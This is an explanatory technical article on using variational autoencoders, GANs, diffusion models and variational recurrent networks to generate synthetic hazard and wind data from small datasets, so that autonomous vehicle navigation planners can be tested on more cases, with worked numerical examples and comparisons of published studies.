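# Using Generative Models to Make Synthetic Environment Data for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation

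## Why navigation tests run short of environmental data

Engineers test an autonomous vehicle's planner, the part of its navigation system that chooses the route, by running it in many different conditions, on a test range or on a computer, and counting how often it does well. Each instance of those conditions is an environment sample, such as a wind field or a map of a flood over several hours. Recorded samples are few, so some engineers now add to them with generative models, programs that learn from a set of examples and produce new ones of the same kind.

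Suppose a drone must carry medicine across a valley where wildfires are burning, and its planner has to decide how much longer a route to accept to avoid the thickest smoke. The developers want to know how the planner will perform over a whole fire season, but they have only 25 recordings of how smoke spreads and thins in such valleys. Tests on those recordings will expose a planner that fails half the time but can miss a rarer weakness. If one smoke pattern in fifty defeats the planner, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the 25 recordings contains such a pattern.

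Bapat, Paffenroth and Cowlagi (2025) studied an abstract version of this situation in *Synthetic Data Generation for Minimum-Exposure Navigation in a Time-Varying Environment*, with 25, 50 or 100 example hazards to learn from. Their group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute has also applied synthetic data generation to aircraft in wind and to a planetary lander.

Cost is the most obvious reason for the shortage. Vehicles are expensive to operate, and a flight test in wind needs a crew, instruments and a day with the right wind. Ballentine, Bapat and Cowlagi (2026), in *Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute data scarcity to the cost, labour and time of field experiments. Camera data add a further cost because someone has to label what each image shows. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving*,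 put the price of labelling one image segment at 0.86 US dollars. An image often has 15 to 30 segments, so labelling it costs between 13 and 26 dollars.

Some conditions are also too dangerous to record, such as the inside of a fire front, and others, such as storms, can't be produced on demand. Song and colleagues point out that most driving data come from routine trips, so the accidents and violations that matter most for safety rarely appear. Driving more miles adds these cases slowly. SAE's *SYNTHETIC DATA and the future of ADAS validation* (2026), a trade article on driver-assistance systems, argues that neither road testing nor large-scale simulation alone can cover the range of weather, low light, traffic and sensor noise that such systems meet.

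### Why a simulator does not fill the gap

Engineers rely heavily on simulation, a cheap way to replace missing recordings with data computed from known equations. Its weakness is model mismatch, the difference between a simulator's predictions and what happens in the world. Mismatch arises because every simulator simplifies, and its builders know some properties of the vehicle and its surroundings only roughly.

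Ballentine and colleagues deliberately mismatched two versions of a Mars lander. In the version that stood for reality, the craft had a mass of 500 kg, a length of 10 m, a drag coefficient of 0.2 and a sideways wind of up to 4 m/s. The simplified version had 450 kg, 11 m, a drag coefficient of 0.4 and no wind. They trained a controller to imitate 25 landings from the first version, and over 200 test landings it missed the target state by an average of 19.4, summing errors in position, angle and speed. When they added 1,000 landings from the simplified version to the training data, the average miss grew to 50.0, because most of the data then described a different craft. The two versions also differed widely in thruster power, so the damage would be smaller with a better simulator.

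Engineers can tune a simulator until its output fits their recordings, a practice called system identification. But a team with only 25 recordings will estimate the simulator's settings poorly.

Random disturbance, or noise, is a further difficulty, because a simulator can't add gusts until someone specifies how strong they are, how often they come and whether one gust tends to follow another. Bapat and colleagues assume that their hazards' equations of motion are known but the character of the noise is unknown, so the few recordings are the only source of information about it. Running the equations without noise produces hazards that are too smooth, and running them with invented noise carries any errors in that noise into the hazards.

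How a team uses extra samples matters as much as how it makes them. Training uses samples to shape the planner, while validation uses them to gather evidence that the finished system works in its intended conditions. Suppose the samples leave out the worst smoke. A planner trained on them will be unprepared for it, but a later test in realistic conditions can catch the fault. If the team uses the same samples for validation, that test also leaves out the worst smoke, so the planner passes.

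The Worcester papers use generated data for different purposes. Ballentine and colleagues train controllers on generated landings and judge them in a separate test environment. Ballentine and Cowlagi (2025) consider a use closer to validation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Minimum-Exposure Paths in Spatiotemporally Varying Scalar Fields*, where they write that analyses of performance and reliability can benefit from tools that "amplify" small datasets. Bapat and colleagues compared generated hazards with the originals but did not run a planner on them, leaving path-planning to future work.

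### How a hazard becomes data

The Worcester group describes a hazard as a threat field, a map that gives the hazard's intensity at each place and time as a positive number. Poudel and Cowlagi (2025), in *Optimal Coupled Sensor Placement and Path-Planning in Unknown Time-Varying Environments*, say the field can represent wildfires, harmful gases or the perceived risk of an attack. Their example is a flood map made from gauge readings during Hurricane Harvey, in which the water level is the threat to an emergency vehicle. Other groups plan routes over similar maps. Qureshi, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sent simulated fleets through radar, plume and wildfire fields and kept exposure 34.6, 20.1 and 27 percent lower, respectively, than a planner that ignored exposure. Munoz (2026), in *Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Navigation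 in Dynamic Smoke Environments*, forecasts the density of wildfire smoke for several drones at once.

Bapat and colleagues write the field as

c(r, t) = 1 + Φ(r)ᵀΘ(t)

Here r is a position on the map and t is the time. Φ(r) is a list of smooth bumps, each of the form exp(−|r − b|² / 2a), where b is the centre of the bump and a sets its width. Θ(t) is a list of heights, one for each bump. The raised T means that each bump is multiplied by its height and the results are added. The 1 is a background level that remains where no bump reaches. Within a sample the bumps stay in place and only their heights change, so a drifting cloud appears as one bump sinking while its neighbour rises.

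The heights follow a second equation:

dΘ/dt = AΘ + noise

The left side is the rate at which the heights change. The matrix A is a table of numbers that sets how each height affects its own rate of change and those of the others. A can be derived from physics, as Poudel and Cowlagi do for heat that spreads according to the diffusion equation. Bapat and colleagues assume that A is known and that it makes all heights decay to zero if nothing disturbs them.

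One bump is enough to see the arithmetic. Put its centre at a point on a map in kilometres, let a = 2, start the height at 8, and let A be the single number −0.2 per hour. At the centre the distance is zero, so the bump has the value exp(0) = 1. Two kilometres away it has the value exp(−4/4) = 0.368. After three hours without noise the height has fallen to 8 × exp(−0.6) = 4.39. The field is then:

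| | At the centre | 2 km away |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 + 8 × 1 = 9.00 | 1 + 8 × 0.368 = 3.94 |
| After 3 hours | 1 + 4.39 × 1 = 5.39 | 1 + 4.39 × 0.368 = 2.62 |

If the fire flares up and the height after three hours is 6 instead of the 4.39 the equation predicted, the field becomes 7.00 at the centre and 3.21 two kilometres away. Both values change together because they depend on the same height, so the noise affects the whole map in a recording. A generator has to reproduce this joint change, which adding an independent random error at each point would not do.

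In *Case Studies of Generative Machine Learning Models for Dynamical Systems*, Bapat, Paffenroth and Cowlagi (2025) record a field's intensity on a 100 × 100 grid at four moments, so one sample has 40,000 numbers and 25 samples have a million. Neighbouring points hold nearly the same value, though, and the dataset contains only 25 observations of how one hazard differs from another. The researchers write that image generators usually need at least tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

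Learning from 25 examples is plausible only because the 40,000 numbers depend on so few variables. Each field in the threat-field study has four bumps, and each bump has a random starting height, width and two centre coordinates, so sixteen random numbers and the noise determine the field. Real hazards may depend on more variables, and real sensor data is sparse. Poudel and Cowlagi assume far fewer sensors than grid points, because cost and battery life prevent a small fleet of drones from covering a flood in time.

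Other conditions can be represented as numbers similarly. Wind and ocean currents take two numbers at each point, one for each direction of flow, and terrain takes a height or a roughness. A camera view is a grid of brightness values. For fog, Song and colleagues describe a 2010 set of 90 images of 18 road scenes, each in one clear and four foggy versions, with the fog computed from a known law of visibility.

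### Two routing problems

A planner needs a goal as well as a map. In both of the Worcester group's problems, the vehicle moves in a plane at constant speed V from a fixed start to a fixed finish, and the planner chooses the vehicle's heading, u, at every moment.

In the least-exposure problem the planner looks for the path that makes

J = ∫ (c(r(t)) + λ) dt

as small as possible, where the integral runs from departure to arrival. In words: at each instant the vehicle pays the threat intensity at its position plus a fixed charge λ, and J is the total bill. Since the speed is constant, λ works as a price on distance. Without some such price the problem can break down. Pachter and Pachter, in *Optimal paths for avoiding a radiating source*, found that a path of least exposure to a single source may be infinitely long, and they put path length into the sum to prevent it.

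A smaller λ makes the route more cautious. Suppose a direct path takes 10 minutes through an average intensity of 6, and a detour takes 16 minutes through an average of 2. The planner adds λ to each path's average intensity, multiplies by the time, and picks the path with the lower total. With λ = 1 the totals are 10 × 7 = 70 for the direct path and 16 × 3 = 48 for the detour, so it takes the detour. With λ = 10 they are 160 and 192, so it takes the direct path. The choice changes at a λ of about 4.7. A fire simulator for robots, described in *Fire as a Service* (2026), shows a similar trade-off in physical units. The shortest path between several fires was 11.3 m long, with a predicted peak radiation of 55.8 kW per square metre. A planner that gave weight to heat took a 16.9 m path and cut the predicted peak to 16.7 kW per square metre.

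In *Case Studies*, Bapat and colleagues use λ to create a model mismatch. Their simulator plans with λ = 1, while the trajectories used as observations come from planners with λ = 2, 5 or 10. The simulator therefore models the vehicle's priorities slightly wrong, as might happen if the vehicle ran someone else's software.

The second problem, which bears the name of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, asks for the fastest route through wind. The wind carries the vehicle along, so its motion over the ground is

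dr₁/dt = V cos u + w₁(r), dr₂/dt = V sin u + w₂(r)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two coordinates of its position and w₁ and w₂ are the wind in each direction at that position. A steady crosswind shows the effect. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and wants to go due north in a 6 m/s wind from the west must point partly into the wind, which leaves it 8 m/s of northward speed. Ten kilometres then take 1,250 seconds where still air would allow 1,000. When the wind differs from place to place, a curved route can beat the straight one.

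Wind pushes the vehicle itself, whereas a threat field affects only the total that the best path minimizes. In both problems, every best path must satisfy known equations, so a generated path can be checked without a recording to compare it with. The samples in *Case Studies* therefore include paths as well as environmental data. A sample for the wind problem contains the wind at 25 places and the best path through it at 25 moments, 175 numbers in all.

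### Distributions, networks and generators

The 25 recordings are samples from a probability distribution that specifies which hazards can occur and how often each does. Nobody can observe this distribution directly, so a generator has to approximate it from the recordings alone.

Statisticians summarise a distribution of single numbers with a few measures. Suppose five fires reach peak intensities of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9. The mean is their average, 5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 4.4, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 2.1. Skewness measures lopsidedness as the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Here it is 1.2, and it is positive because the one severe fire stretches the upper side. Kurtosis is the same calculation with fourth powers, and extreme values affect it strongly. It is 3 for the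 bell-shaped normal distribution and 2.8 for the five fires. The rare, extreme part of a distribution is its tail, and a small dataset contains few values from it.

Researchers often compare two distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the two agree and grows when the first often produces outcomes to which the second gives very low probability. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If one day in ten is gusty in reality but only one in a hundred is in a generator's output, the divergence is about 0.14 when averaged over real days and about 0.07 when averaged over the generator's days. The missing gusts count for more in the first case because gusty days are more common among the real days.

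Most generators today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable settings. A network multiplies its inputs by some of these settings, adds others, passes the results through a simple curved function, and repeats this over several layers. Training changes the settings step by step to lower a loss function, which measures how bad the output is as a single number. A common choice is the mean squared error. If the right values are 9.00 and 3.94 and the network gives 8.00 and 4.94, each is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

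A generative model uses a neural network to turn random inputs into complete samples. The inputs, called latent variables, are a few numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as the normal distribution. After successful training, the samples follow nearly the same distribution as the training data. For the threat fields, the sixteen numbers that describe four bumps would make natural latent variables, but the network does not receive them and has to learn its own compressed description. A variational autoencoder does this by learning to compress samples and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from the training data. After training, generating a new sample with either model takes very little computation.

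### The task, and where the "real" data come from

The task is to use a small dataset of N recorded samples, the real data, to generate a much larger set of new samples, the synthetic data. The synthetic data must be statistically similar to the real data, meaning that the two distributions are close by some stated measure. Bapat and colleagues also ask that generation take little computation, so that the synthetic set can be as large as needed.

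A program that returned the 25 recordings at random would match the small dataset perfectly but add nothing to it. Testers need new samples that resemble the hazards the recordings came from, including hazards nobody recorded. A larger volume of data is no substitute for such samples. *Synthics* (2026), a paper on artificial datasets for engineering, argues that the usefulness of synthetic data depends less on its volume than on how closely its distribution matches the real one.

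The "real-world" data in the Worcester studies are simulated. Bapat and colleagues say so for the threat fields and list using real recordings as a later goal. They solved the height equation numerically many times, drawing each disturbance independently from a normal distribution and leaving out measurement error. In *Case Studies*, they also computed the wind and threat trajectories because they judged that flight tests in wind would take too much time and money. The lander trajectories of Ballentine and colleagues come from a simulation with wind.

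Training on simulated recordings has one advantage. The threat-field study drew its 25 training samples from a pool of 500, which left hundreds of other hazards to compare with the generator's output. A team with only 25 real recordings of a valley has no such pool. But simulation also makes the task easier, because the generator learns from the same matrix A that produced the recordings, and the noise is idealized. For the wind problem, Bapat and colleagues go further and assume a perfect model. They note that their generators do not depend on where the training data come from, so flight data can replace computed data without any change to the models. But real gusts cluster in time and real sensors drop out, and none of the three studies measured how well a generator performs when trained on 25 recordings with these problems.

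## How a variational autoencoder learns from a small dataset

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks that train together, an encoder that compresses samples and a decoder that rebuilds them. After training, engineers generate new samples by feeding random latent variables to the decoder alone.

Compression alone would not make a usable generator. If the encoder gave each recording a single point in the space of latent variables, 25 recordings would become 25 isolated points. A random point would usually fall in a gap between them, where the decoder's output could be anything. The encoder of a VAE instead gives each recording a small cloud, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent variable. At each training step the program draws a point from the cloud:

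z = μ + σε

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder must rebuild the recording from whichever z is drawn, so it learns to produce sensible output for points throughout the cloud. Because the randomness enters only through ε, the program can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result and adjust the encoder accordingly.

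Suppose a recording has two readings of a threat field, 9.00 at the centre and 3.94 two kilometres away. The encoder gives it μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for a single latent variable. If ε is 0.4, then z = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and a half-trained decoder might output 8.00 and 4.94. Practical models are larger. In *Case Studies*, Bapat and colleagues compress wind samples of 175 numbers into 32 latent variables.

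### The loss

Training lowers a loss with two terms:

L = −E[ln p(x|z)] + D(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here x is the recording, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to it given the drawn value z. E is the average over draws of z, and D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the recording's cloud and the standard normal distribution. With several latent variables, the second term is the sum of their KL divergences.

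The first term is the reconstruction error. In most VAEs, the decoder's output for each reading is the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed variance v. The term then equals the sum of the squared errors divided by 2v, plus a constant that does not affect training. With v = 1, the two errors of 1 in the example give (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

The KL term compares the cloud with the distribution that will supply the latent vectors at generation. It has a closed form:

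D = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The KL divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. For the example it is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82, of which 0.50 comes from the mean not being zero and 0.32 from σ being less than 1. The total loss is therefore 1.82.

The two terms conflict. Reconstruction is most accurate when the clouds are narrow and far apart, because each z then identifies one recording. The KL term is smallest when every cloud is the standard normal distribution, but then z contains no information about the recording. Training reaches a compromise in which the clouds overlap and together roughly fill the standard normal distribution, so the decoder gives sensible output for a random draw from it.

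*Drivetrain simulation using variational autoencoders* (Sharma, Urrea-Quintero and colleagues, 2025) explains this sum's basis in probability. Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the generator produces the recordings, but computing this probability means averaging over every possible latent vector, which is rarely feasible. Training instead lowers the loss, which is an upper limit on the negative logarithm of that probability.

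Engineers often put a weight β on the KL term, which has the same mathematical effect as assuming a variance β times as large around each reading. The choice of β matters a lot when the dataset is small. Sharma and colleagues use a weight of 1 with v = 1. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001, which strongly favours exact reconstruction.

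### Near-copies, averages and unused variables

A VAE often has enough parameters to store a small dataset. The plain VAE in the drivetrain study has 347,297 parameters, and its training set contains about 304,000 numbers. Such a network can overfit, learning random details of its training samples along with the general pattern. It may then reconstruct every training sample well but generate mostly near-copies of them from random numbers.

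The KL term does little to prevent this when recordings are few. A latent vector that identifies one recording among N adds at least ln N to that term, on average. For 25 recordings that is 3.2, about as much as four latent variables like the one in the example would add. For 100,000 images it is 11.5. In a sample of 40,000 numbers, better reconstruction can easily offset an increase of 3.2.

Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* that an overfitted generator rarely returns exact copies. Its output clusters around the training samples, which people often can't see. The usual precaution is to hold back some recordings and stop training when the error on them starts to rise. A team with 25 recordings that holds back five has only 20 to train on, and five recordings give only a rough estimate of the error.

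Squared error can also make a VAE produce samples that vary too little. For any latent vector z, the decoder minimizes the expected squared error by outputting the average of the training samples that share that z. Suppose the latent clouds of two recordings overlap, and one recording has thick smoke in the north of the valley while the other has it in the south. In the overlap, the decoder outputs moderate smoke in both places.

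The size of the loss follows from a short derivation. Write each sample as x = m(z) + r, where m(z) is the average of the samples that share z and r is the remainder. For every z the remainder averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with m(z) and the two variances add up:

Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

This is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is how much the average sample changes with z, and the second is how much samples with the same z differ from each other. A decoder that outputs only the average sample for each z reproduces the first term and drops the second.

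The five fires with peak intensities of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, whose variance is 4.4, show the effect. When a VAE with one latent variable, a straight-line decoder and v = 1 fits these peaks as well as it can, the decoder's outputs have a variance of 3.4, because this and v must add up to 4.4. The encoder and decoder together turn the recorded 9 into 8.1. If peaks follow a normal distribution, 2.8 percent of them should reach 9 or more, but only 1.5 percent of the generated ones do. The generated data is therefore missing almost half of the severe fires, which a safety test needs most.

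Adding random noise of variance v to the output restores the total variance. On a map, however, independent noise at each grid point produces speckle rather than the rise in threat over a whole area that a flare-up causes.

The shortfall in variance appears in practice, and more data does not necessarily remove it. Bapat and colleagues trained a plain VAE on 4,000 wind samples, and its synthetic samples had 11 to 21 percent less variance than the training data along the three directions in which the training data varied most.

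In the five-fire example, when v is above 4.4, the straight-line decoder does best by ignoring z. Every generated fire then has the average peak of 5, and the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every recording, so the KL term is zero. This is called posterior collapse. The posterior is the distribution of z given a recording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a general version of the threshold. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most.

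In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) studied a simplified VAE and found that posterior collapse is inevitable, whatever the size of the dataset, when the weight on the KL term exceeds a threshold. They also found that a VAE needs a relatively large dataset before its latent variables can carry much information about each sample.

Collapse of some latent variables can be harmless or even useful. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows theoretically that the loss switches off latent variables whose contribution is too small, which leaves a simpler model. The Worcester threat fields depend on so few numbers that a VAE with 32 latent variables may not need them all. Engineers can find the unused ones by computing the KL term for each latent variable, since it stays near zero for those the decoder ignores.

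Lowering the weight on the KL term reduces collapse and restores some of the variance, but it also makes near-copies more likely. A team has to choose a weight that balances these effects, with only a few held-out recordings to judge by.

### A drivetrain study with 458 training samples

Sharma and colleagues trained VAEs on real measurements from two electric SUVs. The data describe the vehicle's response rather than its surroundings, but they are similarly scarce. The researchers studied jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel when the driver suddenly presses or releases the pedal.

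The team chose VAEs because they train stably, have explicit latent variables that engineers can inspect, and make it easy to add conditions such as a torque. The team considered GANs less suitable for small, noisy datasets because of their adversarial training, and thought diffusion models needed too much data.

The team recorded 1,098 jerk signals on a test bench, each with 60 readings over 1.2 seconds. They kept the 655 whose statistical properties stayed steady over that time, because the next step works best on such signals. They then turned each signal into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of the vibration at 17 frequencies and 39 moments. They trained the autoencoder on 458 spectrograms, used 66 to choose its settings and tested it on 131. The number of latent variables made little difference. The error on the 66 was 0.463 with 16 variables, 0.467 with 32 and 0.451 with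 64, and the team used 64.

The study compared a plain VAE with a conditional VAE, which also receives the torque demand and vehicle type so an engineer can request a signal for chosen conditions. A third model added a mixture of two normal distributions for the latent variables.

| Model | Spectrogram error | Jerk error | Correlation with measured jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.350 | 0.074 | 0.961 |
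| Conditional VAE | 0.370 | 0.107 | 0.959 |
| Conditional VAE with mixture | 0.402 | 0.150 | 0.949 |

The plain VAE rebuilt the test signals best, and adding the mixture gave the conditional VAE 91,000 more settings but did not improve it. These figures measure how well the models rebuild signals they receive, which is easier than generating new ones. The spectrograms record the strength of each vibration but not its phase, the timing of its peaks and troughs. For the table, the team took the phase from the measured signal. A newly generated spectrogram has no measured signal, so an algorithm has to estimate the phase. In the team's test, signals with estimated phase had a correlation of −0.04 with signals that used the original phase, which means no agreement in timing. The generated signals still had their strongest vibrations at 0–2 Hz and 8–12 Hz, as real drivetrains do.

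The VAE also smoothed its output. The plain VAE's error on the spectrograms was 34 percent of their variance, and the larger errors were mainly in weak and noisy regions. Some of what it dropped was measurement noise, which engineers are glad to remove, but the smoothing would be a fault in a test that depends on random disturbances.

Of the 655 signals, 415 came from torques between −100 and 100 Nm, 69 from above 400 Nm and only five from below −100 Nm, so the models had almost no examples of strong negative torque. Selecting only steady signals had already narrowed the range, because the 443 rejected signals included more persistent oscillation and a wider spread of energy. The plain VAE also did not arrange its latent variables by torque. On a score where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by vehicle scored 0.276 and grouping by torque range scored 0.003.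 An engineer therefore can't generate high-torque signals by choosing a region of the latent space, which is the main argument for the conditional version.

Sharma and colleagues compared the conditional VAE with two simulators on 32 test signals. The error was 181.2 for a simple physics model, 1.94 for the conditional VAE, and 0.47 for a hybrid that corrects the physics model with a network of seven million parameters. The team had not refined the physics model to industrial standards, so its large error is weak evidence of how the VAE would compare with a good simulator. The hybrid's lead over the VAE is more informative, but the hybrid needs more inputs and the team considers it much more data-intensive.

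### GANs and diffusion models on small datasets

There is a strong case against using a GAN with a small dataset. A GAN's generator learns only from the output of the discriminator, a second network that classifies samples as real or generated. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes how the discriminator tends to memorise the real samples during training. With 25 recordings, it can soon reject anything that is not one of them, and its output then no longer helps the generator improve. One remedy is to apply the same random alterations to real and generated samples before the discriminator receives them. This works better for photographs than for hazard data, since rotating a flood map can put the water uphill.

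GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. In *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that GANs produce sharp images but suffer from mode collapse and unstable training. Bapat and colleagues encountered mode collapse with 3,000 wind samples, far more than a typical flight campaign would yield.

The argument that diffusion models need too much data has weakened. A diffusion model adds random noise to training samples in many small steps and trains a network to predict the noise. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Wang and colleagues describe the training as more stable than a GAN's and the samples as diverse, but generation may take hundreds or thousands of steps.

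The main danger of training on few samples is that the model copies them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reviews mathematical results showing that a diffusion model with a perfect fit can generate only its training data. Real networks produce new samples because their fit is imperfect. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found, for images and text, that models learn the general pattern before they begin to memorise, so stopping early helps. However, according to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), theory predicts that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the number of samples. If that holds for very small sets, a model would start copying 25 recordings 4,000 times sooner than 100,000 images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a mixture of copies and new images even with 1,000 training images.

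Researchers have found ways to use diffusion models with less data. *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models* (2025) reduces overfitting by transforming the noisy inputs during training, though training may take longer. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses only one image and replaces training with an exact formula for removing the noise. But one image can't show how images differ, and a planner's tests need to cover those differences.

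Diffusion models now often outperform VAEs in direct comparisons. *Data augmentation using diffusion models to enhance inverse Ising inference* (2025) tested generators on a physics problem with 40 interacting variables and 2,000 observations. The diffusion model's samples gave better estimates of the interactions than the VAE's samples, which tended towards an average. The researchers left GANs out because these often produced nearly identical samples. When Arroyo Galende and colleagues added noise to the training of image generators to protect privacy, the VAE deteriorated faster than the GAN and the diffusion model.

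The comparison by Huang and colleagues is the closest to environmental data. They trained each model, without pretraining, on one record of 100,000 readings. One test case used the equation for a quantity that decays towards its average while noise disturbs it, which also describes the height of a single bump in the Worcester threat fields. The VAE matched the distribution of individual values slightly better than the diffusion model, so its samples do not always vary too little. But it missed how each value depends on earlier ones. Its error on the frequency spectrum, which captures that dependence, was 40 to 860 times the diffusion model's. Results on a fluctuating energy from molecular simulations were similar. The diffusion model took 35 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences and the VAE took a hundredth of a second, but this difference hardly matters to a team whose flight tests take days.

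The generated sequences were as useful for estimating the original record's statistics as 2.5 to 5 times as much real data. Generating more than about 40 times the length of the record brought no further improvement, because a generator can't add information that its training data lack.

Huang and colleagues, however, had one long record, which they cut into about 10,000 overlapping windows of 1,024 readings, fewer than 100 of which would fit in the record without overlapping. This works because the process behaves the same way at all times. A month of wind measurements from one site could be cut up in the same way, and a diffusion model looks like the better choice for such data. A fire changes as it starts, spreads and burns out, so 25 fires provide only 25 samples of a fire's whole course. For a few dozen such events, the VAE remains a reasonable first choice because it trains in under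 a minute on data of the size Huang and colleagues used, and engineers can check it for unused latent variables and missing variance. However, it has difficulty capturing how one moment relates to the next, which is a serious drawback for hazards that move.

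## Adding time with recurrent networks

The performance of a planner that reacts to a moving hazard depends on the order of events, so its test samples must have a realistic order. Suppose a drone must cross a mountain pass where smoke comes and goes. Its planner launches in the first hour that the threat intensity at the pass is below 3, and the drone arrives an hour later. If the hourly intensities are 6, 6, 2 and 2, the planner launches in the third hour and the drone encounters an intensity of 2. If the same values occur in the order 2, 6, 6 and 2, it launches in the first hour and the drone encounters an intensity of 6. A generator that drew each hour independently could match the real mix of values exactly and still produce these sequences far too often or too rarely.

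A VAE can learn order if each sample contains the whole sequence. Bapat and colleagues built a VAE that takes the four maps of a hazard as four layers of a single image. But such a network can only produce sequences of the length it trained on, and it must learn how smoke thins separately for each hour, even though the physical rule stays the same. A recurrent neural network (RNN) applies the same rule at every step.

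### A network with a memory

An RNN works through a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers h that it updates as it goes:

h_t = f(x_{t−1}, h_{t−1})

Here x_{t−1} is the previous observation, h_{t−1} is the previous memory, and f is a neural network with the same settings at every step. A second network turns the current observation and the memory into an output, such as a forecast of the next observation.

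A simple memory averages the previous observation with the old memory: h_t = ½x_{t−1} + ½h_{t−1}, starting from zero. Suppose the smoke reading at the pass goes from 3 to 5 on one day and from 7 to 5 on another. The current reading is 5 on both days, but the memory is 1.5 on the first and 3.5 on the second. The output network can therefore learn to forecast 7 on the first day and 3 on the second. An RNN learns what to store during training.

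A plain RNN always reaches the same state from the same past observations, and randomness enters only when it draws its output. In *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015) argue that this suits speech badly, because a speaker's voice affects the whole sound wave in a consistent way and small independent errors in the output can't imitate that. Flare-ups on a smoke map pose the same problem. When Chung and colleagues gave a plain RNN normally distributed outputs, it generated something close to pure noise.

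### The variational recurrent neural network

Their solution, the variational recurrent neural network (VRNN), puts a VAE at every time step and links the steps with a memory. The encoder and decoder both receive the memory from the step before:

- Encoder: (μ_t, σ_t) = e(x_t, h_{t−1}), and z_t = μ_t + σ_t ε
- Decoder: x̂_t = g(z_t, h_{t−1})
- Memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t, z_t)

The hat marks the decoder's version of the observation. The memory update now includes the current observation and its latent variables, so h_{t−1} summarises everything up to step t−1. The decoder can get the expected course of the hazard from the memory, so z_t only needs to encode what was unpredictable in that step.

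Training lowers the VAE's loss at each step, added up over the sequence:

L = Σ_t { −E[ln p(x_t | z_t, h_{t−1})] + D(N(μ_t, σ_t²) ‖ N(0, 1)) }

Bapat and colleagues use this version, with a squared error for the first term. Their VRNN compresses each map of 10,000 numbers into 16 latent variables through a layer of 40 units, so the encoder and decoder together have over 800,000 weights. A network of the same shape that took in all four maps at once would need about four times as many. Sharing the weights across time steps also gives the networks more examples to learn from, because 25 recordings of four maps contain 100 maps and 75 changes from one map to the next. However, the recordings still show only 25 hazards.

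### Generating a four-step sample

Generation does not use the encoder. The program starts with an empty memory, draws z_1 at random, and runs the decoder to get the first map. It updates the memory with that map and z_1, draws z_2, and continues this way until it has four maps.

A toy VRNN that generates one number, the height of a bump, shows the steps. Its memory stores only the last height. When the memory is empty, the decoder gives 8 + 2z_1. After that, it gives 0.8 times the stored height plus 0.5z_t, so the bump loses a fifth of its height every hour, apart from random disturbances.

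| Hour | Random draw | Decoder's calculation | Height | Height without later disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 + 2 × 0.5 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.8 × 9.00 − 0.5 | 6.70 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 × 6.70 + 1.0 | 6.36 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 6.36 + 0.1 | 5.19 | 4.61 |

The draw of 2.0 in the third hour adds 1.0 to the height, and 0.8 of that remains in the fourth. A planner in this test would face a flare-up that persists and fades, as real flare-ups do. The Worcester VRNN works the same way but uses 16 draws at each step, and its decoder produces a whole map each time.

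### Learned and fixed priors

In the toy, every z_t comes from the standard normal distribution. The distribution that supplies the latent variables at generation is called the prior, and in the original VRNN a further network computes a new prior at each step from the memory:

(μ_{0,t}, σ_{0,t}) = prior(h_{t−1}), and z_t is drawn from N(μ_{0,t}, σ_{0,t}²)

The second term of the loss then compares the encoder's cloud with this learned prior instead of N(0, 1). For one latent variable the divergence is

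D = ln(σ_0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_0)²) / 2σ_0² − ½

The cloud in the earlier VAE example, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, has a divergence of 0.82 from the standard normal distribution. If the network had used its memory to predict a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence would be only 0.08. A learned prior therefore reduces the penalty for latent variables that carry information the past already implies.

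In principle, the model can represent the same distributions with the fixed prior. The decoder also receives the memory, so it can compute μ_0 + σ_0 z from a standard normal z, and the memory update can do the same. This shift and rescaling does not change the divergence. The cloud in the example gets a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and its divergence from N(0, 1) is again 0.08. So the two versions differ in how easily they train.

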